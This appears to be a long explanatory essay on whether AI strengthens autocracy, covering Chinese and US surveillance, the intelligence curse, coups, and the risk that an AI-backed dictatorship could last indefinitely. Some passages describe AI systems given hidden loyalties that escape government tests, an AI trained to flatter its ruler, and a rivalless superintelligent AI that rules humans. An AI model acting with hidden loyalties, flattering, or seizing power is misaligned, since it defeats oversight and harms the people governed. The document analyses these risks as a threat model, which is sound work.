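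Recorded dissent in China has both risen and fallen since 2025, so protest counts do not settle whether AI surveillance makes the state too strong. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded 1,392 acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. In June 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cited the rise in dissent as a reason to doubt that surveillance gives China's rulers full control. But Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded only 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. The third quarter had 948, about a third fewer than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

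Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the fall. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by an estimated 50%. The fall in recorded protests could therefore reflect fewer protests or just fewer surviving posts. Most protesters are workers, homeowners and villagers with local grievances such as unpaid wages. A state can tolerate many such protests while preventing the national organisations that would give society real power.

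Most of this evidence concerns cameras, facial recognition and older software. Language models can also be used to investigate people in depth. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that a suspected Chinese government-aligned operation had used its Claude models to compile dossiers on Tibetan organisations, Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders and Falun Gong practitioners. The operators collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and the floor plans of religious buildings. Nobody has yet measured how much this kind of investigation weakens the groups it targets.

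Carrozza and colleagues suspect that AI will matter most in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China built its surveillance system over decades, on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local officials. Other governments can now buy much of the technology as a package, and Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have shown interest. The corridor model supports this concern, since extra state power does the most damage where society is barely keeping up with the state.

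### What American agencies do

Free countries use many of the same tools. Reporters and officials have documented a good deal of this use in the United States, but campaigners draw conclusions that go further than the documented evidence, and some of the most frightening accounts are fiction.

American agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers. An official report declassified in 2023 confirmed that the intelligence services do this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a person's phone location over an extended period. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls such purchases "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

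Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Palantir software to find people to deport. The news site 404 Media reported that one app, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map, with a dossier on each and a score for how likely their address is to be correct (quoted in Epstein, *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, 2026). The State Department has also used AI to look for signs of support for terrorism in the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, under its "Catch and Revoke" programme (Axios, March 2025, cited in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, 2025).

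Local police use cameras from the company Flock to record number plates and follow vehicles. Epstein, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, argues that federal agencies often benefit when local police buy such systems. Cavedon and Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, warn that Flock's technology can track dissenters. Their warning is about what the technology can do, and does not by itself show that the government uses it against dissenters nationwide.

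Epstein goes further and calls the United States a "digital police state". The documented programmes are serious, particularly for immigrants, but the label is a political judgment. Epstein also writes that automation means staff numbers no longer limit how much the government can monitor. This is roughly true of reading data, but ICE still needs officers to make arrests. The prediction that the government will turn the same methods on citizens is plausible, because the databases already contain information about them.

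Ball's article opens with an imagined crackdown in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that join protesters' private chat groups, then uses facial recognition to pick out the members in the street. Ball calls this a "near-future hypothetical" but claims that all the necessary technology already exists and that only policy and budgets stand in the way. The Claude dossiers make the claim about technology believable.

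No study like the one by Beraja and colleagues exists for the United States, so nobody knows whether these tools have reduced protest there. Meanwhile, society is pushing back. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, describes opposition to Flock as completely nonpartisan, and the Massachusetts Senate has passed a data privacy bill. This is how the Red Queen effect is supposed to work, though people can only oppose systems they know about.

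### Why AI may serve autocrats badly

AI surveillance makes mistakes, and these are especially common when it looks for something rare. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 plotters. A detector correctly flags 99% of plotters and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It finds 990 plotters but also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 innocent people, which is 99,990. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

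$$\frac{990}{990 + 99{,}990} \approx 1\%$$

so about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent. Some variations show when this problem matters.

| Made-up case | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plotters, 99% accurate detector | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Stricter detector: finds 80% of plotters, clears 99.9% of others | 800 | 9,999 | 7% |
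| Second 99% accurate test, with unrelated errors, on those flagged in the first case | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 500,000 likely protesters instead of plotters, 99% accurate detector | 495,000 | 95,000 | 84% |

The stricter detector spares 90,000 innocent people but misses 200 plotters instead of 10. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A regime angers innocent people if it sets a low threshold for suspicion and misses real opponents if it sets a high one. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering will not remove the dilemma, because threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them.

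The dilemma is real, but a ruthless ruler can tolerate much of it. A second test helps greatly if its errors are unrelated to the first's, although in practice both might mistake the same journalist for a conspirator. If one officer spent a day checking each of the 100,980 people flagged in the first case, the work would occupy only about 460 officers for a year. At the Stasi's staffing ratio, a city of this size would have had 55,000 officers. The errors matter much more if the regime arrests everyone it flags. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that the police platform in Xinjiang has led to interventions based on uncertain, probabilistic results. A government willing to detain innocent people has less need for an accurate detector. The detector also threatens a free society because, as the last row of the table shows, ordinary protesters are common enough for it to identify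 them well.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control, meets a backlash and abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's "zero-COVID" policy. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict controls, protests spread across the country, with people holding up blank sheets of paper. The government announced a sweeping relaxation on December 7. Heavy surveillance did not prevent a national protest, but the episode is weaker evidence about calibration, because people were mainly angry about the lockdowns and would have been even if the software had made no mistakes.

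Autocrats also have trouble getting honest data. If people fear punishment, they hide their opinions, and the ruler may not discover how unpopular the regime is until a crisis. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that this is why authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls and petition systems. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, used Chinese censorship data to test whether AI solves the problem. The more past censorship and repression there was, the less accurately AI identified content to censor, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

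Yang's result applies best to systems that learn from what people say in public. People can easily praise a leader they dislike, but they would find it harder to fake their movements, purchases and contacts every day for years. Language models also learn from text written in freer countries, which could teach them to recognise criticism that Chinese users no longer dare to post. AI may therefore become quite good at finding a regime's active opponents while remaining poor at measuring how many silent citizens would join them.

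A regime can benefit when people believe its surveillance systems see everything, even if they don't. According to the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and advise democracy activists to show people where the systems fail. Masks and coded language, for example, defeat some systems. This advice will become less useful as the technology improves, because a regime whose models can read every message and compare it with years of earlier ones has much less need to bluff.

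## Would rulers still need their citizens?

A ruler who can watch everyone may still have to bargain with them. The Elector of Brandenburg negotiated with the Estates in 1653 because he needed their money, and he stopped once he had his own tax collectors. In other countries, rulers needed their citizens for longer, and citizens got more in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, after a war in which it had depended on conscripts and munitions workers. Following Acemoglu and Robinson, Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that European elites handed wealth and power to democratic states because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories.

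AI could end this bargain by taking over what rulers have mainly needed citizens to do, which is work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. This danger would exist even if AI did nothing to increase surveillance.

### How the argument runs

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep a government working for them. Explicit control includes votes and public consultations. Implicit control comes from the government's reliance on people's labour and cooperation, because it cannot ruin its workers without ruining itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

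If AI replaces people throughout the economy and the state, implicit control disappears. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps human staff loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps human analysts worries about falling behind a rival state. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic freedoms or even food.

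Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people either because people bring in taxes and profits or because they can threaten those in power. Once AI can do people's work, they say, schools and hospitals no longer earn the state a return. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists use to explain why many countries rich in oil or minerals treat their people badly.

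The argument has four steps. Rulers share power because they need people, AI removes that need, the profits from AI reach the rulers, and rulers who no longer need people take back the power they shared. The last step is the weakest, at least in established democracies. Retired people do little paid work, don't fight in wars, and cost the state a great deal in pensions and health care, yet politicians compete for their votes.

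It is also uncertain how soon AI will replace most labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, think it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment, though they cite early signs that it is hurting early-career workers more than experienced ones. Drago and Laine themselves expect robots to arrive later than AGI, so rulers would need plumbers and soldiers for longer than they need analysts.

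### A budget without workers

A made-up country shows what would happen to the government's finances. Its national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital receive 40. (According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.) The government taxes wages at 35% and income from capital at 20%. AI then reduces labour's share to 10%, while tax rates stay the same.

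| Made-up economy | Wages | Capital income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Share of revenue from wages | Revenue lost if wages halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 29 | 72% | 36% |
| With AI, same output | 10 | 90 | 3.5 | 18 | 21.5 | 16% | 8% |
| With AI, output triples | 30 | 270 | 10.5 | 54 | 64.5 | 16% | 8% |

If output does not grow, the government loses a quarter of its revenue just as people who have lost their jobs need help. Carvalho expects a squeeze of this kind. The government would have to raise its tax on capital from 20% to about 28% merely to restore its earlier revenue. If output triples, the government has more than twice as much revenue as before.

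In both cases, the government has much less to lose from its people's misfortune. A slump or a long general strike that halved wages would cost it 8% of its revenue with AI, compared with 36% before AI. The pre-AI loss would have been larger in practice, because idle factories earn no profits either.

The state's return on looking after people also falls. Suppose a school programme costs 1 a year and eventually raises all wages by 5%. Before AI, it brings in 1.05 in extra tax and pays for itself. In the richer economy with AI, it brings in only about 0.53. But the programme would now take up 1.6% of the government's revenue instead of 3.4%, and AI tutors might make it cheaper still. The government has less reason to fund schools but can afford them more easily, so a lot depends on who can put pressure on it. Drago and Laine similarly argue that parents may always want a human teacher for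 their children, but that this does not give a state a reason to pay for one, which is a good argument where parents have no vote.

Higher taxes on wages would not restore the old dependence. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2025) for the most a government can raise from labour:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

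Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the ceiling falls from 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40% to less than 10% when it is 90%. The made-up budget also leaves out taxes on consumption, which Irwin and colleagues prefer while people are still the main consumers. But people without wages could pay those taxes only out of benefits, savings or income from capital.

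With all this revenue from capital, rulers would depend on a few owners and engineers instead of millions of taxpayers. Carvalho predicts that the government would have to strike a deal with the AI companies, which would then gain a say in how it spends money. Many countries would not even get this revenue, because the companies would be abroad and could record their profits in tax havens.

### What oil states show

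Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which get their revenue largely from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their people's work. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest that people will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets start to look like those of rentier states.

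However, the share of revenue that comes from a resource is a poor warning sign by itself. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, almost the same share as the Congo gets from mining. Yet Norway is one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) had objected that most such studies compare different countries over fairly short periods. A long history of bad government may make a country a dictatorship and also leave it dependent on oil, because other industries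 could not develop there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to produce dictatorship.

Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view hid a shift in the 1970s, and that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, a resource strengthens a dictator only when the state receives the money. The same would presumably apply to AI, so it would matter whether its profits go to the government, to private owners or to another country.

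Even the studies that find a resource curse mostly show that oil keeps dictators in power, not that it destroys democracies. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. It put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) also counts Botswana among the successes. Drago and Laine are right, though, that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's and that building them quickly is hard.

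Dictatorships with similar resources can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine take an example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty. (Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty too, which is hard to square with these figures.)

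Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money spend it on welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear will protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a rebellion early and put it down with drones. In any case, Omanis got hospitals but not the power to remove the sultan. They live much better than people in Equatorial Guinea, but their situation resembles relative disempowerment more than a liberal order.

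The comparison with oil probably understates the danger from AI, because oil money can pay soldiers and tax inspectors but cannot replace them. While Norway was getting rich, its government still needed Norwegians to staff its police stations and courts, and any of them could have refused an unlawful order. Oil states therefore provide evidence about what happens when rulers stop needing people's taxes, but little about what happens when they stop needing people's obedience.

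### When soldiers and officials refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, but the elite troops they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

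South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but 190 members got in and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the failure of martial law to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

When soldiers refuse orders, they do not always protect a free government. Kapp reached Berlin partly because the regular army would not fire on the rebels. A few refusals also may not stop an order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but he went to prison and other commanders carried out the order.

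Weapons affect how many people a ruler has to persuade. Drago and Laine give the example of ancient metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so mass armies replaced the elite and power spread more widely. Autonomous weapons could concentrate military power again. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that automated policing would reduce the number of officers a commander has to win over, which would make autocracy easier to set up and keep. Police robots are still at an early stage, so the need to win over officers will not disappear soon.

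Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience because, without openly refusing, they can delay an abusive policy, leak it to the press or fail to cooperate. They can do this because politicians cannot see everything they do or know what they really want. Nagawa argues that AI is closing this information gap. Governments are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine it. Without AI, a minister would probably never notice an official who takes two weeks longer than her colleagues over every deportation file. Software that compares case records, emails and door-entry logs could flag her in the first month.

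This threat could arise well before AI can replace officials, because a leader only needs to frighten them. Governments can also monitor their staff more easily than they can monitor the public, since they own the computers their staff use and can make monitoring a condition of employment.

Using AI to monitor officials might not work as well as leaders hope. The calibration dilemma from *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* applies to disloyal officials as much as to dissidents. Officials who know that software is measuring their speed can also rush through files and make mistakes that courts have to correct. Still, there are reasonable arguments for closer monitoring. Railways helped the US federal government catch corrupt customs officers, and a newly elected government may find officials delaying lawful policies that voters asked for. But the same software can find thieves, shirkers or whistleblowers,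 and the person in charge decides which to look for.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many others to join in or stand aside. The three researchers describe several ways AI could remove that need.

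A head of government or a military commander might replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of to the law. Someone who helped build the systems might give them a hidden loyalty that government tests would not detect. Or a few people in a company or a government might keep the most capable AI for themselves and gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development. Plotters could combine these routes, and they would not all have to be in government.

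Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the argument rests on what AI may be able to do. It is strongest for a state that has already handed much of its army and administration to AI. Even with good plans, a group without robots would still need people to hold buildings and arrest opponents. Armed forces also tend to test new equipment for years, though fear of a foreign rival could shorten the testing.

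Developers could train military AI models to refuse unlawful orders, as they already train models to decline some requests. An AI soldier might refuse such orders more reliably than a frightened conscript. But copies of one model will tend to behave alike, whereas human soldiers decide separately whether to refuse.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

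$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If 20 copies of a single model replace the commanders and all decide alike, the chance of a refusal is still only 10%. Real commanders are not fully independent, since they watch what the others do, and one refusal may change nothing, as Xu's case shows. Still, a plotter who depends on a human army has to worry that many different people might refuse. Identical AI systems could be an excellent safeguard if their developers trained them well, but whoever can alter the model can remove every refusal at once.

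### Can people keep power without being useful?

The political influence of retired people suggests that voters can have power without being economically useful. A government that eliminated pensions would lose the next election, whatever the state of its budget. Laws can also protect people whom nobody in power needs, because judges do not consider how much tax a claimant pays.

But an election or a court ruling takes effect only if somebody carries it out. Today thousands of officials, soldiers and police officers do so, and most would hesitate to obey a president who had lost an election. If AI replaces the workforce while people still staff the courts and security services, a democracy has a fair chance of repeating Norway's experience. If AI also replaces the people who enforce the rules, votes and rights will depend on whoever controls the AI. Obedience therefore matters more than taxes,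 even though the intelligence curse is mostly about money.

Kulveit and colleagues add that people could lose influence while every institution stays formally in place. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and interpret existing ones. Citizens would still vote, but the law could become too complicated for them to understand or use without AI. This is plausible, although most people already need a lawyer to read a tax code, and cheap AI help could make the law easier to use.

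International competition is a more serious problem for the view that votes are enough. In the made-up economy where output triples, wages fall from 60 to 30. The government could replace the lost 30 with just under half its revenue, but a rival that left its people poor could spend that money on computing power and weapons. Drago and Laine think this could discourage any state from paying a basic income. Competition does not force every country to abandon such support, since rich democracies spend heavily on pensions while competing with harsher states. But today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs.

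Some economists expect even a selfish ruler to show restraint. Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who can take a share of everything people produce has an "encompassing interest" in keeping them productive. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this argument, originally about human rulers, to a superintelligent AI that has no rivals and cares nothing for humans.

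In each period the ruler can steal everything or take a moderate tax. Stealing brings in $S$ at first but only $s$ in every later period, because people stop producing much that anyone could take. Taxing brings in $T$ every time, where $S > T > s$. If $\delta$ is the value the ruler puts today on one unit of income in the next period, taxing is at least as good when

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T$$

The left side is the ruler's discounted future loss from impoverishing people, and the right side is the extra gain from stealing now. If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 60 and $s$ is 20, the ruler will tax rather than steal if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, but a human dictator who fears losing power next month might not be.

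The condition does not depend on how much people produce in total. If AI made human work a tenth as valuable, the figures would be 10, 6 and 2, and the ruler would still tax when $\delta$ is at least 0.5. However, the model leaves out other uses for the land and electricity that people use. If AI could earn the ruler 8 a year from them, a ruler who cared only about income would take them and give up the 6 in tax.

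Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, its time may be too valuable to use on simple jobs, so there is a gain from leaving those to people. This argument is sound, but it does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Drago and Laine cite an analysis by Matthew Barnett, who argues that competition with AI could push wages below what people need to survive, because AI does not have to eat.

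Thompson also argues that people could protect themselves without overpowering the AI, either by moving to a less greedy ruler or by refusing to produce a surplus until the ruler paid in advance. Both depend on somebody wanting what they produce, so emigration is a weak threat if no country needs more workers. Even where the ruler is restrained, it is what Thompson calls a rational autocrat. It lets people keep enough to go on producing, but they have no rights that it must respect. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that a powerful ruler would destroy its subjects, but hardly any reason to expect that they would be free.

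Spreading the ownership of AI would help more, because people would have income that did not depend on their work. In the hypothetical economy where output triples, capital earns 270. If the public owned a quarter of it, they would receive 67.5 before tax, more than all the wages paid before AI. But a share in a company is a legal claim, and a ruler who controls the courts and police can cancel it. For this reason, Drago and Laine want people to control AI systems directly as well as receive money from them. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap enough for small organisations to run on their own computers, so the leading companies could no longer coerce people by cutting off access. Carvalho thinks the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made this future more likely. Owning a model would not protect people from military force, but it would leave them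 with something others might want to buy.

### A weaker society with no stronger state

A strike, one of society's means of checking the state in the corridor model, works by stopping work that owners or rulers need. If AI keeps the factories and ministries running, a union has less power even with the same membership and funds. Society can therefore become weaker relative to the state even if the state gains no new capacity.

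The made-up Country B was on course for the inclusive outcome. If AI leaves its state's power at 0.60 but lowers society's power from 0.30 to 0.10, Country B ends up in the same despotic outcome as when technology strengthened the state.

Even the most secure democracies in the example would be at risk if society's power fell by more than 0.4. Treating the loss as a single drop understates the risk, because AI would also make every later strike less effective and give people less reason to organise one.

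Citizens would lose less power if they kept some other hold over their rulers, such as the ability to vote them out, ownership of the machines, or service in an army that could refuse to shoot. Some workers could become more powerful for a time. A ruler who relied on AI would need the people who repair power lines and keep data centres running, and a strike by a few thousand of them could do more damage than a march by a million office workers. They would keep that power until robots could do their work.

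## Could an AI-backed dictatorship last indefinitely?

A ruler who no longer needs the people could still lose power in other ways. Totalitarian states demand complete obedience and enforce it with surveillance, mass violence and an official ideology, yet most have been short-lived. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four, and the Communist Party ruled Russia for 74. North Korea's Kim family has lasted 78 years so far. Some researchers fear that AI could produce stable totalitarianism, in which a totalitarian regime survives for centuries or millennia.

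### Why past regimes ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. Hitler's regime fell in a war. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find successors as committed as its founders. This is hard while freer countries exist. The state needs scientists and officials who know what its rivals are doing to avoid falling dangerously behind, but people who see how the rivals live may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

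In a 2010 post on Econlib, Caplan took this argument to an extreme. He claimed that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not evil enough, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Nobody can test this claim, and the Soviet Union had other problems. Its economy was failing, and farming and industrial lobbies blocked many of Gorbachev's reforms. A change of leader also doesn't usually destroy a regime. The Soviet party survived six such changes before Gorbachev's reforms, and the Kims have twice passed power from father to son. Succession seems to be most dangerous when a regime already has other serious problems.

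### What AI does to each cause

Some rulers have tried to avoid succession by prolonging their own lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recounts that Kim Il-sung had blood transfusions from young Koreans, and that Kazakhstan's president Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on life-extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up such research. A ruler could also leave the state to an AI system with orders to keep pursuing the same goals. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines that Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. But the ruler would have to hand over real power before dying, because generals or relatives who still controlled the data centres could switch the AI off.

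Disloyal elites would be less of a threat if AI replaced most of the soldiers and officials who might turn against the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies, so that the workforce's loyalty would not weaken over time. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile adds that better lie detection could help a regime exclude people who did not believe in its ideology.

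The few people who could alter a dictatorship's AI models would be extremely dangerous to its ruler. They could make the models secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes such hidden loyalties, which would threaten a dictator as much as a parliament. Stalin could have a suspect general shot, but a ruler who suspected the army's software would have to trust engineers to inspect it.

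Economic failure has been a particular problem for closed societies. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that repression, censorship and surveillance can hurt innovation directly, although the data a state collects on its people can speed up AI research. If AI did most of the research, a regime could let its models read and debate ideas that it forbade its citizens to discuss. It could also learn from abroad without sending anyone there, which would weaken Caplan's dilemma. But AI would not stop a ruler from making terrible decisions. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials inflated harvest figures because telling the truth was dangerous. Sensors could measure harvests directly, but a ruler who punishes bad news might also train the AI to flatter.

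Foreign armies removed the Nazis, Japan's wartime government and the Khmer Rouge. AI could help either side win a war between a dictatorship and its rivals, but it might also make every country harder to invade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers AI that would let a country commit irrevocably to using weapons of mass destruction in retaliation for an attack, even at great cost to itself. North Korea's nuclear weapons already make an invasion very risky, and an automatic response would make it even riskier to assume that the regime was bluffing.

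Ideas from abroad can undermine a regime by showing people that life could be different and that their neighbours think so too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains that authoritarian rulers have the strongest reason to restrict information that helps people coordinate. A social media platform decides whether a user's post can circulate, while a model's developer decides what the model will write or help with. A worker who asks an approved chatbot how unions formed elsewhere might get an answer that leaves out the strikes. Such control can work without being complete. But the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the older 80,000 Hours profile, points out that the internet and encrypted messages also help rebels. A foreign model that runs on an ordinary laptop could help them even more, if people could get one.

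MacAskill thinks a dictatorship might eventually have no need for censorship. Most of the population could be AIs that the regime designed to support it, and biological technology might let the regime choose children's preferences as well. This would prevent dissent more thoroughly than any police force could, but it depends on technology far beyond anything that exists.

### The case for lock-in

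Lock-in is a state of affairs that nobody, inside or outside it, can change once it has begun. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define it somewhat more loosely in *AGI and lock-in*. They count a feature of the world as locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, so their definition covers a ruler who could change course but almost certainly never will. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

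In MacAskill's summary, a ruler writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The ruler either gives the AGI control of the police and army or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that do not. The regime stores copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, officials or other AIs reload a copy to check that those systems still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The constitution could be liberal, so a regime locked in this way would not necessarily be a tyranny.

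The argument depends on several assumptions. AI has to be able to run the security forces and maintain the power stations and chip factories, or human workers could still bring the system down. Somebody has to want a permanent regime and gain enough control to install it, and no rival or saboteur can ever become strong enough to destroy it. Above all, the AI has to stay aligned with the ruler, meaning it keeps doing what the ruler intended even in situations nobody foresaw.

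Reloading the original AI helps with alignment only if the original was aligned, since any hidden flaw would be in every copy. The original would also have no information about inventions made centuries later, so it would judge them badly unless it learned about them, which might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue more persuasively that a text or a model can be preserved than that an AI would keep applying it the same way in an unfamiliar world.

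Suppose a regime keeps ten copies of its AGI, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and replaces any that it loses. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or one in 100 billion billion. Copying therefore protects well against fires and worn-out hardware, but not against a lost war, a successful hack or a flaw that all the copies share.

If $r$ is the yearly risk of collapse from all causes, and it stays constant, a regime has an even chance of lasting $T$ years when

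$$(1-r)^T = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

| Years with an even chance of survival | Highest yearly risk of collapse |
|---|---|
| 70 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 1.4 million |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse about 14,000 times lower than one with an even chance of lasting 70 years. MacAskill could answer that the risk need not stay constant. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Once a society has made nearly every possible discovery, new inventions can no longer upset it, and a ruler without rivals cannot lose a war to one. But the regime would have to survive until then, through what would probably be the fastest technological change in history.

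Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but has admitted how uncertain it is. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and named it as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important one. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, later gave a much more detailed argument that lock-in would be technically possible, but it does not show that anyone will bring it about.

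### One government or many

A world government would remove two of the causes of collapse, because there would be no foreign army to defeat it and no freer country to learn from. Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, warns that such a government could become a global tyranny "from which there may be no escape".

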